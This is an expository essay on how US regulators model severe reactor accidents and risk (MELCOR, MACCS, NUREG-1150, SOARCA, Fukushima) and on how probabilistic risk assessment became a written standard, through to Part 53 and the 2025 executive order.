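An event tree can show how a reactor loses its cooling, but not how fast the core then melts or where the radioactive material goes. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 addressed those questions with rough calculations and a good deal of judgment. After Three Mile Island, the NRC paid for experiments on melting fuel and for computer programs, which engineers call codes, that simulate an accident from the first failure to the resulting cancer deaths. Most of this work in the United States is now done with MELCOR, which calculates what happens inside the plant, and MACCS (the MELCOR Accident Consequence Code System), which calculates what happens outside it. Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico develops both codes for the NRC.

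### Inside the plant

The analyst has to choose a scenario before running the simulation. A common choice is a station blackout, in which a plant loses both outside power and its diesel generators. In one version for the Peach Bottom plant, batteries power the controls of a steam-driven pump for four hours. Soon after the batteries run out, the pump stops, and the water around the fuel boils away.

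*MELCOR Computer Code Manuals* (Humphries, Figueroa Faria and colleagues) describes MELCOR as the successor to an older set of programs, the Source Term Code Package. A user divides the plant into volumes, such as a pipe or a room, and specifies the openings between them. At each small time step, the code calculates how much water, steam and heat move between volumes. It also divides the core into pieces and tracks the temperature of each.

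At about 1,200°C the zirconium tubes around the fuel begin to react quickly with steam:

Zr + 2H₂O → ZrO₂ + 2H₂ + heat

Each tonne of zirconium that reacts produces about 44 kilograms of hydrogen. The reaction also releases heat, which speeds it up, so a damaged core can melt quickly. Molten fuel slumps to the bottom of the reactor vessel and may melt through it and erode the concrete below.

Meanwhile iodine and caesium leave the fuel as vapor. Much of the vapor condenses into fine particles, which stick to pipes, settle on floors or end up in water. The amount that reaches the open air is roughly a product of three fractions:

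released = (leaves the fuel) × (escapes the reactor's pipes) × (escapes the containment)

With illustrative fractions of 80, 30 and 5 percent, 1.2 percent of the core's caesium escapes. The last fraction depends heavily on when the containment fails, because particles keep settling inside it. A containment that fails after a day releases much less than one that fails after an hour.

### Outside the plant

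MACCS takes the source term from MELCOR and spreads it over the countryside. The NRC's *Severe Accident Risks* (1990), a study of five plants that engineers call NUREG-1150, used an early version and sets out the steps. The analysts tracked 60 radioactive substances in nine chemical groups and ran each release through about 160 kinds of weather recorded at the site. For each, the code calculated a plume that travels in a straight line and spreads in a bell-shaped curve. Directly downwind, the concentration at ground level is

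C = Q / (π u σᵧ σ_z) × exp(−H² / 2σ_z²)

where *Q* is the amount released per second, *u* the wind speed and *H* the height of the plume. The two σ terms are the plume's sideways and vertical spread, which grow with distance. The formula is quick to compute and works tolerably for averages over many kinds of weather. It is a poor guide to where one particular plume will go if the wind turns.

The code then calculates the dose people receive from the passing cloud, contaminated ground, inhaled air and food. The dose depends on how soon they leave, so the analyst must also specify an evacuation. In NUREG-1150's main case, 99.5 percent of the people within 10 miles of the plant evacuated after a delay taken from its emergency plan. The analysts also ran cases in which people sheltered indoors, or stayed until 12 to 24 hours after the plume had passed.

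The code calculates deaths last, counting early deaths from very high doses separately from cancers. For cancer, analysts usually assume that risk is proportional to dose, however small the dose. At a typical risk of 5 percent per sievert, a million people who each receive one thousandth of a sievert would suffer 50 fatal cancers. Nobody has been able to confirm that such small doses cause cancer at this rate, and the total can depend heavily on whether the analyst includes those doses.

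### Checking the codes

Sandia National Laboratories lists experiments, international benchmark problems and real accidents among the evidence for MELCOR's physical models. Its *MELCOR Validation* says it is desirable for developers to have a test available when they add a new model. That is not always possible, because experiments on melting reactor fuel are expensive and slow.

One of the most ambitious experiments was the Loss-of-Fluid Test in Idaho, a working reactor that engineers built to cut off its cooling. It produced 50 megawatts of heat, about a sixtieth of a large plant's output. Between 1976 and 1985, the engineers ran 38 tests, many of them imitating broken pipes. In the first large-break test with a nuclear core, the fuel tubes reached about 520°C, far below the regulatory limit of 1,200°C. In the last test, the engineers let a bundle of 100 fuel rods overheat until it partly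 melted.

The Phébus program, at Cadarache in southern France, also tracked the radioactive material. In five tests between 1993 and 2004, researchers overheated small fuel bundles, usually of about 20 rods a meter long, and traced the material they released through a model cooling circuit into a model containment. The fuel lost its shape at temperatures several hundred degrees below the melting point of pure uranium dioxide. Silver from the control rods bound iodine in the water at the bottom of the containment, but some iodine appeared early as a gas, which is harder to trap. Code developers revised their models of fuel melting and chemistry to match these results.

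A large reactor has around 40,000 fuel rods, each nearly four meters long, and no one will melt a full core as an experiment. Experiments that melt small bundles of rods give good information about chemistry but much less about how an entire core collapses, or where and when the vessel fails. Three Mile Island provided one full-scale case, but operators restored cooling before the fuel escaped the vessel. Predicted deaths are even harder to check, because a few hundred extra cancers would be undetectable among the million or so that a population of five million would have anyway.

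### NUREG-1150 and its seven panels

In the 1980s many of these experiments had not happened yet, and the NRC wanted a new estimate of accident risk with the uncertainty clearly stated. Failure to do this had been a main complaint against the 1975 study. NRC contractors reanalyzed the Surry and Peach Bottom plants and added Sequoyah in Tennessee, Grand Gulf in Mississippi and Zion in Illinois. The first draft, in 1987, drew about 800 pages of comments, and the revisions were so extensive that the NRC told people to stop using that draft.

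Where data were lacking, the project asked experts, using a formal procedure that people in other fields have since studied and adapted. Seven panels of three to ten people, drawn from industry, universities, the NRC and its contractors, considered questions such as how much hydrogen a melting core produces. The experts first received training in probability and practiced on almanac questions with known answers, which tends to show people how overconfident they are. They then had one to four months to study the evidence and do their own calculations.

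When a panel met again, its members discussed their methods but not their final answers, because people in a group drift toward agreement. Two analysts, one who knew the subject and one who knew how to turn opinions into probabilities, then interviewed each expert, usually alone. Each expert checked the written record of his or her own judgment, and the project gave every expert equal weight in the average.

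This was much better than an unexplained guess by one analyst, but averaging the experts' estimates can produce a figure that none of them believes. If half a panel puts the chance of a containment failure at 95 percent and the other half at 5 percent, the average is 50 percent. The experts divided in roughly this way over whether molten fuel would burn through the steel shell of Peach Bottom's containment. Later experiments and analysis did more to settle that question than a larger panel could have.

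| Plant | Equipment failures and operator errors | Fire | Earthquake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surry | 40 | 11 | 25 or 120 |
| Peach Bottom | 4.5 | 20 | 3 or 77 |
| Sequoyah | 57 | not studied | not studied |
| Grand Gulf | 4 | not studied | not studied |
| Zion | 340, or 62 after changes to the plant | not studied | not studied |

*Average estimates of core-damaging accidents per million reactor-years.*

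The two earthquake figures come from two expert-based estimates of how often strong earthquakes occur, one by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and one for the electricity industry. The NRC considered both methods sound, but their results for Peach Bottom differ by a factor of about 25. Three of the five plants have no estimate for earthquakes or fires, even though these made up most of Peach Bottom's total.

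Station blackout was a leading cause of core damage at several of the plants. In *Perspectives and Uses*, the final part of the study, the NRC staff credited Peach Bottom's low figure partly to four diesel generators that its two reactors could share. Surry's estimate had fallen since 1975 partly because its two reactors could now use each other's water and pumps. These improvements help only if the neighboring reactor isn't in trouble too. The NRC also advised caution with any core damage frequency below 10 in a million, because the study left out some kinds of accident.

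At Surry, the estimated average toll from internal failures was about 2 early deaths per million years of operation, and well over 2,000 times as many fatal cancers. The uncertainty ranges did not cover the consequence models because the schedule left no time for that, so the only variation the results reflected outside the plant was in the weather.

### SOARCA

After the terrorist attacks of 2001, the NRC studied what an attack on a reactor could do and concluded that its older accident studies were too pessimistic. It began a new project on Peach Bottom and Surry and published the results in 2012 as the *State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses (SOARCA) Report*. NUREG-1150 had estimated the total risk from thousands of accident sequences, whereas SOARCA simulated a few in detail, using MELCOR and MACCS with realistic inputs where earlier analysts had chosen pessimistic ones.

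The analysts selected scenarios with an estimated frequency above 1 in a million per year, or above 1 in 10 million if radioactive material would bypass the containment. They ran each scenario twice. In one run, the crew used emergency equipment, such as the portable pumps and generators that plants had acquired after 2001, and either prevented core damage or delayed or reduced the release. The table gives the results of the other run, in which those measures failed.

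| Scenario | Frequency per million reactor-years | Hours until release | Fatal cancers per 100,000 people within 10 miles, if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peach Bottom, blackout with batteries | 3 | 20 | 9 |
| Peach Bottom, blackout without batteries | 0.3 | 8 | 20 |
| Surry, blackout with batteries | 20 | 45 | 5 |
| Surry, blackout without batteries | 2 | 25 | 9 |
| Surry, same, with a burst steam generator tube | 0.4 | 3.5 | 30 |
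| Surry, pipe break outside the containment | 0.03 | 13 | 30 |

In SOARCA, the risk of early death was essentially zero in every case. The NRC compared these results with a 1982 study that assumed the loss of all safety systems and of the containment within an hour and a half. That study estimated 92 early deaths for Peach Bottom and 45 for Surry, and assumed that 67 percent of the core's caesium escaped. The caesium release in SOARCA was about 2 percent or less.

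Much of the difference comes from calculating how the containment would fail instead of assuming it would fail quickly. In the new simulations, the core took longer to melt through the vessel, and Surry's containment leaked slowly instead of bursting. More of the radioactive material settled out or stayed in water, as the experiments had suggested. Researchers had also concluded that some violent events that worried analysts in the 1970s, such as a steam explosion strong enough to break the containment, were very unlikely. Because most releases began many hours into the accident, most people nearby had already left.

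### Objections to SOARCA

Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group often critical of the NRC, obtained a 2010 draft through a freedom of information request. Lyman (2011) pointed out in *NRC Study Shows the Serious Consequences of a Fukushima-Type Accident* that the draft implied an average of nearly 1,000 cancer deaths within 50 miles of Peach Bottom, even with early evacuation. The NRC preferred to publish the risk to each person, which is easier to compare with ordinary cancer risk and with its safety goals. Both descriptions are fair, since about 5.5 million people live within 50 miles and 1,000 deaths among them is a risk of 1 in 5,500 each. But a reader who sees only the individual risk can easily miss how many people share it.

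The frequency cut-off attracted more technical criticism. A very rare accident could matter more than a common one if it were bad enough. The result also depends on how finely analysts divide the possibilities, since splitting a scenario at 2 in a million into four equal parts puts each part below the cut-off. In 2008 the NRC's own Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards recommended full Level 3 assessments of the two plants before the project moved on to others.

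The NRC explained that the cut-off focused attention on the more likely accidents. The table provides a better justification. The analysts kept two scenarios that their own estimates put below the limits (the Peach Bottom blackout without batteries and the Surry pipe break), and neither was severe enough to make up for its rarity. Multiplying frequency by cancer risk gives about 1 in a billion per year for Surry's most common blackout and about 1 in 100 billion for the pipe break. This is decent evidence about the scenarios the team examined, but it can't settle whether any it never simulated were severe enough to make up for their rarity. The NRC later started a Level 3 assessment of the Vogtle plant in Georgia, according to the National Research Council.

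Critics also doubted that 99.5 percent of people within 10 miles would evacuate as planned, particularly after an earthquake strong enough to black out the plant. The NRC replied that participation in real evacuations is usually high. It also modeled larger evacuation zones and damaged roads and bridges, and found that the cancer risk changed little. Most of that risk came from people who later returned to slightly contaminated homes, so how quickly they left mattered less. The reply is weaker for a fast release, such as one from a burst steam generator tube.

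Eleven outside experts reviewed SOARCA for technical accuracy, according to the NRC's *SOARCA Peer Review Report* (2010). But SOARCA covered one reactor at a time, left out the pools where plants keep used fuel, and did not report how much land would become uninhabitable. Less than a year after the peer review, the Fukushima accident in Japan involved several reactors and their used-fuel pools, and made nearby land uninhabitable.

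### Fukushima

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and about 50 minutes later a tsunami some 14 meters high flooded it. The plant's operator, TEPCO, had prepared for 6.1 meters. Its engineers had calculated a possible height of 15.7 meters in 2008, but managers sent the question out for further study. The National Research Council found that Japan's nuclear engineers had published guidelines for earthquake probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) by 2006 but still had none for tsunamis in March 2011. In 2003 the regulator had let plant owners decide whether to do PRAs at all.

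The physics of the Fukushima accident was mostly unsurprising. Station blackout was a familiar scenario, and the NRC's contractors had been simulating it for Peach Bottom, a plant of similar design. The Japanese analysts had erred in choosing scenarios, leaving out tsunamis and treating each reactor separately. Problems at one reactor made those at others worse. The explosion at Unit 1 damaged a power cable that workers had just laid for Unit 2, and hydrogen from Unit 3 exploded in the Unit 4 building, even though Unit 4's reactor contained no fuel.

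Suppose two identical reactors each have a core damage frequency of 10 in a million per year, and 4 of the 10 come from causes that strike both. The site then has a yearly frequency of 16 in a million for damage to at least one core and 4 in a million for damage to both. An analyst who studies each reactor separately would miss the frequency of accidents that damage both. Analysts made this kind of calculation in the 1980s for the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire, but few others followed, and Seabrook's owners never finished its second reactor.

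Teams from several countries later reconstructed the Fukushima accident with MELCOR and similar codes. They reproduced the main rises and falls in pressure and calculated that Unit 1's core began to melt within hours. They concluded that nearly all of its fuel had left the core, and in 2015 detectors that use cosmic rays to image the inside of the building found almost no fuel in the core. The estimated caesium release to the air, about 1 to 3 percent of what the three cores held, was close to SOARCA's figures and far below the 67 percent assumed in 1982.

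This is encouraging, but analysts who already know the outcome can adjust uncertain inputs, such as how much fire-engine water reached the core, until the calculated pressures match the measured ones. The codes still gave different results for how the cores collapsed and how much hydrogen formed. The steam-driven pump at Unit 2 ran for almost three days without battery power, although SOARCA's analysts had assumed that such a pump would fail soon after the batteries did.

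The consequence models had a larger gap, because MACCS estimates deaths from radiation but not from evacuation and displacement. An analyst who relies on it alone will make evacuation look safer than it is. In the Fukushima accident, radiation caused no confirmed early deaths, but dozens of hospital and nursing-home patients died during or soon after the evacuation, and officials later attributed more than 2,000 deaths in Fukushima prefecture to the stresses of the disaster and displacement.

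In 2012 the NRC ordered US plants to keep enough portable pumps and generators to serve every reactor on a site at once, to install better gauges on their fuel pools, and to fit stronger vents on containments like Fukushima's. Owners also had to reassess the earthquake and flood hazards at their plants. A 2019 rule made the equipment requirement permanent, but the commissioners removed a proposed requirement to protect the equipment against the reassessed hazards. Japan replaced its regulator, and the new one required plants to prepare for larger tsunamis and for severe accidents.

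The NRC continues to use SOARCA's approach. It says later applications include reviews of new designs such as NuScale and a decision about moving used fuel out of pools sooner. Sandia has also extended MELCOR to reactors with other fuels and coolants (World Nuclear News, *Sandia extends computer modelling code to advanced reactors*, 2021). There is much less experimental evidence for some of these reactors than for water-cooled plants.

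### Emergency exercises

People often call emergency exercises "simulations" too, but these exercises train and test people. Since 1980, US plants have had to hold a large one with state and local authorities about every two years. Controllers feed scripted readings to the crew, who must recognize the emergency, declare it within 15 minutes and recommend whether the public should evacuate. The script usually includes a radioactive release within a working day so that every team has something to do. A good performance is evidence that the staff can communicate and make decisions, but not of how likely the accident is or how many people it would kill.

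According to the National Research Council, operators at many US plants train on simulators that run accident sequences from their own plant's probabilistic risk assessment, whereas several Tokyo Electric Power Company plants shared one training center, which made plant-specific scenarios impractical. Forecasting during a real accident is much harder than simulating one for training. Japan had a computer system for predicting where a plume would go, but in March 2011 nobody could supply the source term (the amount, type and timing of the radioactive release), and officials did not use the system's rough maps to direct the evacuation. Some residents of Namie fled northwest, into an area where heavy fallout then came down.

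Other fields have adopted exercises far more readily than simulation. Electric utilities, health agencies and banks rehearse disasters, although their exercises draw at least as much on military war games as on reactor safety. In June 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency held the federal government's first tabletop exercise on an AI security incident. An exercise needs a plausible script and the right participants, and it can be useful even if the script is wrong. Predicting harm as MELCOR and MACCS do requires known physical laws and experiments to check each stage. Chemical companies have both and routinely model toxic clouds. AI researchers have begun to build scenario models of harm, but they have no equivalent of the Phébus experiments to test them against.

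## How reactor risk assessment became a written standard

By the early 1980s American engineers knew how to estimate the risk of a reactor accident, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) did not decide how much risk was acceptable until 1986. Engineers took until 2002 to agree on what a competent probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) must contain, several years after the NRC began using PRAs to relax its requirements.

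### The 1986 safety goals

The commissioners began with the principle that living near a nuclear plant should add no significant risk to a person's life or health, then turned it into two numerical objectives. For the average person within a mile of a plant, the risk of early death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk from all other accidents. For the population within 10 miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1 percent of the cancer risk from all other causes.

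It is easy to turn these percentages into a number per person per year. Lochbaum (2000), in *Failing the Grade*, a critique of plant risk studies for the Union of Concerned Scientists, gives the number of Americans who died in accidents in 1997 as 95,644. The population was about 268 million, so each person's risk was

95,644 ÷ 268,000,000 ≈ 3.6 in 10,000 per year

and 0.1 percent of that is 3.6 in 10 million. The NRC uses a slightly higher accident risk from the early 1980s, 5 in 10,000, which makes its objective 5 in 10 million, or 1 in 2 million. Cancer kills about 2 in 1,000 Americans a year, so the cancer objective is 2 in a million.

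The objective for early deaths covers only people close to a plant. If 2,000 people lived within a mile of each of 60 plants (an illustrative figure), it would allow 0.06 early deaths a year among all of them. Lochbaum instead read the goal as permission for reactors to kill about 95 people a year nationwide, or 100,000 people in one accident every thousand years. His other complaint, that people mind one catastrophe more than the same number of scattered deaths, is stronger. The objectives limit the risk to each person nearby, so a plant outside a large city can meet them as easily as a remote one, and neither objective counts cancers more than 10 miles away.

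To check a plant against the health objectives, an analyst needs a Level 3 PRA, which few plants had. The NRC therefore adopted substitutes that an analyst can calculate without modeling the countryside: a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 per year and a large early release frequency of 1 in 100,000. NRC staff later justified these numbers with results from the five-plant study of 1990. In the worst case they found there, a large early release gave the average person within a mile about a 3 percent chance of early death. The yearly risk is then

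1/100,000 × 0.03 = 3 in 10 million

which is just below the objective. The same reasoning for cancer, with a 0.4 percent chance of a fatal cancer after core damage, gives 4 in 10 million, well below the objective of 2 in a million. The substitutes are therefore reasonable for large water-cooled reactors, but they depend on how those reactors fail and what they release.

### Guide 1.174

In 1988 the NRC asked every plant owner to search for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident, and all chose to do a PRA. Owners soon wanted to use the results to argue that some requirements cost a lot and added little safety. The commissioners partly agreed, and in a 1995 policy statement they called for more use of PRA "in all regulatory matters", as far as the methods and data allowed, but only as a complement to deterministic analysis and defense in depth.

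Apostolakis described a pattern in how industries adopt PRA. Safety engineers distrust it at first, then use it to find weaknesses they had missed, and eventually trust it enough to drop requirements that contribute little to safety. In his account, American nuclear power reached the last stage in 1998, when the NRC issued Regulatory Guide 1.174, 23 years after the Reactor Safety Study.

The guide explains how an owner can use a PRA to justify a change to a plant's license. The change must comply with the regulations (unless the owner is asking for an exemption), preserve defense in depth and keep sufficient safety margins. Any increase in risk must be small, which the guide defines numerically. The owner must monitor the change's effects afterward.

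| Increase in core damage frequency | Increase in large early release frequency | Usual response of NRC staff |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Below 0.1 | Consider the change, unless the plant's total risk looks unusually high |
| 1 to 10 | 0.1 to 1 | Consider it if the plant's totals are below 100 for core damage and 10 for large early releases |
| Above 10 | Above 1 | Normally reject it |

*Frequencies per million reactor-years.*

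Take the illustrative plant with two diesel generators, where a blackout damages the core 21 times in a million years once the analyst allows for shared causes. Suppose the owner has always overhauled the generators while the reactor was shut down, and now wants to overhaul each one for seven days a year while it runs. For 14 days a year the plant would have only one generator, which fails with probability 0.05. During those days the core damage frequency from a blackout would be

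0.03 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 150 in a million per year

and the average over the year would rise by

(150 − 21) × 14/365 ≈ 5 in a million per year

If all other accidents add 40 in a million, the plant's total core melt frequency rises from 61 to 66 in a million, which is below 100. If one core melt in ten causes a large early release, the frequency of such releases rises by 0.5, to 6.6 in a million. Both results fall in the middle row, so the staff would consider the request. They might still want the owner to bring in a portable generator and avoid the storm season. If the owner asked for 15 days per generator, the core melt frequency would rise by 10.6 in a million, and the staff would normally refuse.

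If the analysis also includes the storm surge that floods both generators once in 10,000 years, the plant's total rises to 166 in a million and the unchanged seven-day request fails as well. An owner whose analysts had never thought of the surge would get permission. Under the guide, owners were to consider what their PRAs left out, but in 1998 the NRC had neither written a standard for what a PRA must contain nor endorsed anyone else's.

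### Twin plants with different risks

Lochbaum showed how much this mattered by comparing the risk studies of nearly identical plants. Callaway in Missouri and Wolf Creek in Kansas share one standardized design. Callaway's analysts found that the most likely cause of core damage was a broken pipe flooding Room 3101, which contains electrical equipment. Wolf Creek has a Room 3101 too, but its analysts considered core damage from a flood there one-tenth as likely. Their estimate for a small pipe break was one-twentieth of Callaway's.

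The owner of the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee first estimated one core-damaging accident there in 3,030 years, about nine times the rate at Sequoyah, the owner's older plant of similar design. It later revised the estimate to one in 12,500 years. Lochbaum suspected that the owner had adjusted the inputs until the answer met the NRC's goal. The analysts may instead have removed pessimistic assumptions that they could not defend. Without a standard, an outsider could not easily tell which explanation was right.

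Indian Point 2 and 3 in New York are weaker evidence because their core damage frequencies differed by 27 percent, which is very little for a PRA. In 1984 the NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA) Reference Document* warned that two analysts' results could differ by a factor of three or more even with data and models fixed in advance.

Lochbaum also checked one estimate against experience. An owner of two boiling-water reactors had calculated that their backup shutdown system would fail once in 16,666 attempts. At that rate, tests at all 35 such American reactors combined should reveal one failure every 40 to 119 years. A quick search of NRC records found three plants that had reported a disabled system between December 1996 and August 1998. At one of them, the system had been useless for at least 13 years.

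Lochbaum's other complaint was that the studies assumed plants with no design errors, no aging equipment and no violations of NRC rules. At a 1999 briefing, the NRC's head of research conceded that PRAs ignored design errors, because a plant either has such a mistake or it doesn't. The studies also attributed only 5 to 8 percent of risk to human performance. When researchers at a national laboratory analyzed 20 real incidents, they put its average contribution above 90 percent. (Investigators tend to pick incidents in which somebody made a mistake, so the true figure is probably lower.)

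The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards replied to the critique in October 2000. In his 2003 defense of PRA, Apostolakis cited an NRC finding that only 1 percent of the design violations that plants reported in 1998 had any safety significance. The finding is a useful correction to Lochbaum's raw counts. But the NRC had documented 3,540 design errors between 1985 and 1994, and if 1 percent of those mattered, plants had about 35 significant errors that the risk studies had assumed did not exist.

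### How a committee writes a standard

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published the first standard for probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) in 2002. It covered accidents that start inside the plant while the reactor is at power. The American Nuclear Society (ANS) wrote standards for assessing risks from earthquakes, fires and other hazards, and in 2008 the two societies combined their work into a joint ASME/ANS standard.

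The American National Standards Institute accredits the bodies that write such standards and sets the procedures they follow. A working group of volunteers produces a draft, and a larger committee votes on it. On a safety standard, no single interest, such as plant owners or manufacturers, may hold more than a third of the committee's seats. Anyone may comment on the draft, and the committee must respond to each objection. Members who vote against the draft must give reasons. If the committee cannot satisfy them, it sends their objections to all the voters, who may then change their votes. Approval requires much more than a bare majority but not unanimity. Someone who still objects can appeal on the ground that the committee broke its own procedures.

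These rules keep one company from writing a standard to suit itself, but they do less to bring in the industry's critics. Writing a standard takes years, and people whose employers pay for their time do most of the work. For PRA, those employers are plant owners, reactor vendors, consulting firms, national laboratories and the NRC. Critics also have to buy the finished document, because the societies hold the copyright.

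The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 nevertheless requires federal agencies to use consensus standards instead of writing their own, unless that would be illegal or impractical. An agency that writes its own must explain why to the White House budget office. Congress wanted to save the government the cost of duplicating private work and to spare companies from meeting separate specifications for federal and other purposes. Agencies also gain access to expertise they may lack. NRC rules now routinely include a statement on consensus standards, as the October 2026 rule on demonstration reactors does.

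The PRA standard contains several hundred requirements, which specify what an analyst must do but mostly leave open how. For example, analysts must include common-cause failures among similar components and justify their method for estimating them, but they can choose the method. Analysts can therefore adopt better methods without waiting for a new edition, but two competent teams can follow the standard and still get different answers.

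Many requirements come in grades called capability categories. At Category I, an analyst may use industry-wide failure rates, while Category II requires the plant's own records for the most important components. Category III required still more detail, but recent editions have dropped it. The grades apply to the parts of a PRA rather than to the whole, and the owner has to show that each part is good enough for the decision at hand. An owner who wants to relax a fire-protection requirement, for example, needs a good fire model, even if the rest of the PRA is mediocre.

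The standard also requires a peer review. A team of outside analysts, often from other plants and consulting firms, typically spends about a week checking the model against every applicable requirement and lists the faults it finds. The reviewers sample the calculations instead of repeating them. The owner must fix the faults or show that they do not affect the decision. An owner who later adopts a new method must have the affected part of the model reviewed again.

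The NRC made the standard and peer review part of its own decisions through Regulatory Guide 1.200, which it issued for trial use in 2004 and in final form in 2007. In the guide, the NRC endorses the standard, with listed exceptions. If an owner's PRA meets the standard and has passed peer review, NRC staff do not examine the basic model in depth and can concentrate on the assumptions that matter to the request.

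All of this is voluntary for existing plants, but a 2007 regulation requires owners of new plants to have a PRA by the time they load fuel. The PRA must cover every kind of event for which an NRC-endorsed consensus standard existed a year before loading. So when the committee finishes a standard for a new hazard and the NRC endorses it, owners of future plants become legally required to analyze that hazard without any change to the regulation.

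### How far the standard answered the critique

The standard dealt with the carelessness that Lochbaum had found. In the studies of the 1990s, owners had defined "core damage" differently, some by the water level in the reactor and others by the temperature of the fuel tubes. Analysts now have to justify such definitions, document their assumptions, and keep the model up to date with the real plant. If the results for Callaway and Wolf Creek differed by a factor of 20 today, reviewers should at least be able to find out why.

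The standard did much less to address the accidents that PRAs leave out. An analyst can meet it without estimating the chance of an undiscovered design error, and most PRAs still include little analysis of operators who take a wrong action believing it is right. The main standard covers core damage and large early releases from reactors, so it does not address used-fuel pools or the number of people an accident would harm. Owners also keep their full models private, which makes it hard for an outsider to repeat Lochbaum's comparison.

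### Reactors that have no core to melt

Core damage frequency makes little sense for some new designs. In some molten-salt reactors, the fuel is already liquid in normal operation. Other designs use fuel particles with ceramic coatings that withstand temperatures far above those in any expected accident. For such reactors, the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade group, published a method called NEI 18-04 in 2019, and the NRC endorsed it the next year in Regulatory Guide 1.233.

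Instead of asking how often the core is damaged, the designer works out the frequency of each type of accident and the radiation dose it would give a person at the site boundary over 30 days. The designer then plots the accidents on a chart and compares them with a line called the frequency-consequence target. The line passes through these points:

| Frequency per plant-year | Dose at the site boundary, in millisieverts | Frequency × dose |
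|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 250 | 0.025 |
| 1 in 2 million | 7,500 | 0.004 |

A dose of 7,500 millisieverts would probably kill the person who received it. The last column shows that the target becomes stricter as accidents get worse. The target allows an accident expected once in 10,000 years to give only 250 times the dose of one expected every year, so it takes some account of Lochbaum's point about catastrophes.

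An analyst could keep every accident below the line on the chart by splitting a single accident into many rarer ones. To prevent this, designers must group similar accidents together and compare the plant's total risk with the 1986 health objectives. They count frequencies per plant instead of per reactor, so the chart includes accidents that strike several reactors at once, which the assessments at Fukushima left out.

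In 2021 ASME and ANS published a probabilistic risk assessment standard for non-light-water reactors, which the NRC endorsed for trial use in 2022. It covers accidents from the initiating event to the off-site dose and classifies their outcomes by categories of radioactive release instead of core damage. The method is more general than the older one, but there is less data to support it. Designers of water-cooled plants can draw on thousands of reactor-years of failure data, while designers of molten-salt pumps have very little.

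NEI 18-04 helped applicants choose which accidents to analyze and which equipment to treat as safety-related, but it left the older regulations in force. White (2024) explains in *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* that applicants still had to comply with rules written for water-cooled reactors or request exemptions one at a time. In 2019 Congress ordered the NRC to write new rules, which became known as Part 53, for any kind of reactor.

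NRC staff wanted Part 53 to make the health objectives binding for the first time. White, whose organization promotes advanced reactors, objected that this would force every applicant to produce a detailed PRA even if a simpler analysis could show that a small reactor was safe. The commissioners rejected the staff's plan. One set of edits that the NRC published deleted the limits from the draft on the ground that the safety goals apply to the industry generally and "are not for plant-specific applications."

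The final rule took effect in April 2026 as an optional alternative to the older rules. Applicants propose their own measure of overall risk and their own target, then defend both to the NRC. According to *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), an analysis by the law firm K&L Gates, probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is now central to classifying equipment and planning for emergencies, where it used to be mostly supplementary. According to the NRC's overview of the rule, *Part 53*, applicants may replace the PRA with other systematic methods and use ordinary industrial standards for some components. They no longer have to meet the single-failure criterion, which requires a reactor to survive an accident plus one extra failure.

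*Part 53*, from the pro-nuclear Breakthrough Institute, criticizes the rule for never defining a single standard for "safe enough". An applicant therefore has to guess what the staff will accept, and the staff could accept different levels of risk from different companies. Binding health objectives would have prevented that, but they would have required more analysis for small reactors.

### The 2025 order

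On May 23, 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations. Executive Order 14300 gave the agency 18 months to finish and set an 18-month limit on decisions about new reactors. It directed the NRC to reconsider how it regulates low doses of radiation and to cut the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the minimum that the law requires. An earlier order had made the rules of the NRC and other independent agencies subject to White House review.

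The rewrite involves 47 regulations, 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents, according to a September 2026 letter from Patty Murray and Marcy Kaptur, two senior Democrats on the congressional committees that fund the NRC (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). The proposed overhaul of reactor licensing alone ran to 553 pages, according to *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026).

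Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) describes the NRC's October rule on demonstration reactors as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the order. Applicants who rely on a demonstration must still identify differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that in November the NRC announced a rule focusing the advisory committee's reviews on new designs and other important safety issues.

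The committee's chairman supported the change, and it has backing in both parties. *Nuclear Regulatory Reform Beyond the Permitting Bill* (Finan, 2026) reports that a House committee had unanimously approved a bill in September that would let the advisers decline to review applications with nothing novel in them. Sparing experts a tenth review of the same design is sensible, but somebody has to decide in advance that an application contains nothing new, and the advisers have sometimes been useful because they noticed what others had missed.

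### Did the rules cost too much?

Many people who want more reactors believe that the NRC's rules raised costs far more than they reduced risk. The 1970s provide good evidence that the rules raised costs. The energy economist Charles Komanoff found that the real cost of building each kilowatt of American nuclear capacity rose by 142 percent between 1971 and 1978, and he attributed most of the rise to new safety and environmental requirements. White notes that the Congressional Budget Office blamed much of the delay in construction on changing requirements, which forced companies to redesign plants they were already building. Delay is expensive because the owner pays interest on billions of dollars while the plant earns nothing.

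Expensive reactors can also lead to deaths if utilities burn coal instead. A common estimate from European data is that air pollution and accidents from coal kill about 25 people per terawatt-hour. A 1,000-megawatt reactor produces about 8 terawatt-hours a year, so a coal plant in its place would kill about 200 people a year, far more than any plausible estimate for the reactor. This argument was very strong in 1980 but is weaker today, when the alternative to a reactor is often gas, wind or solar power.

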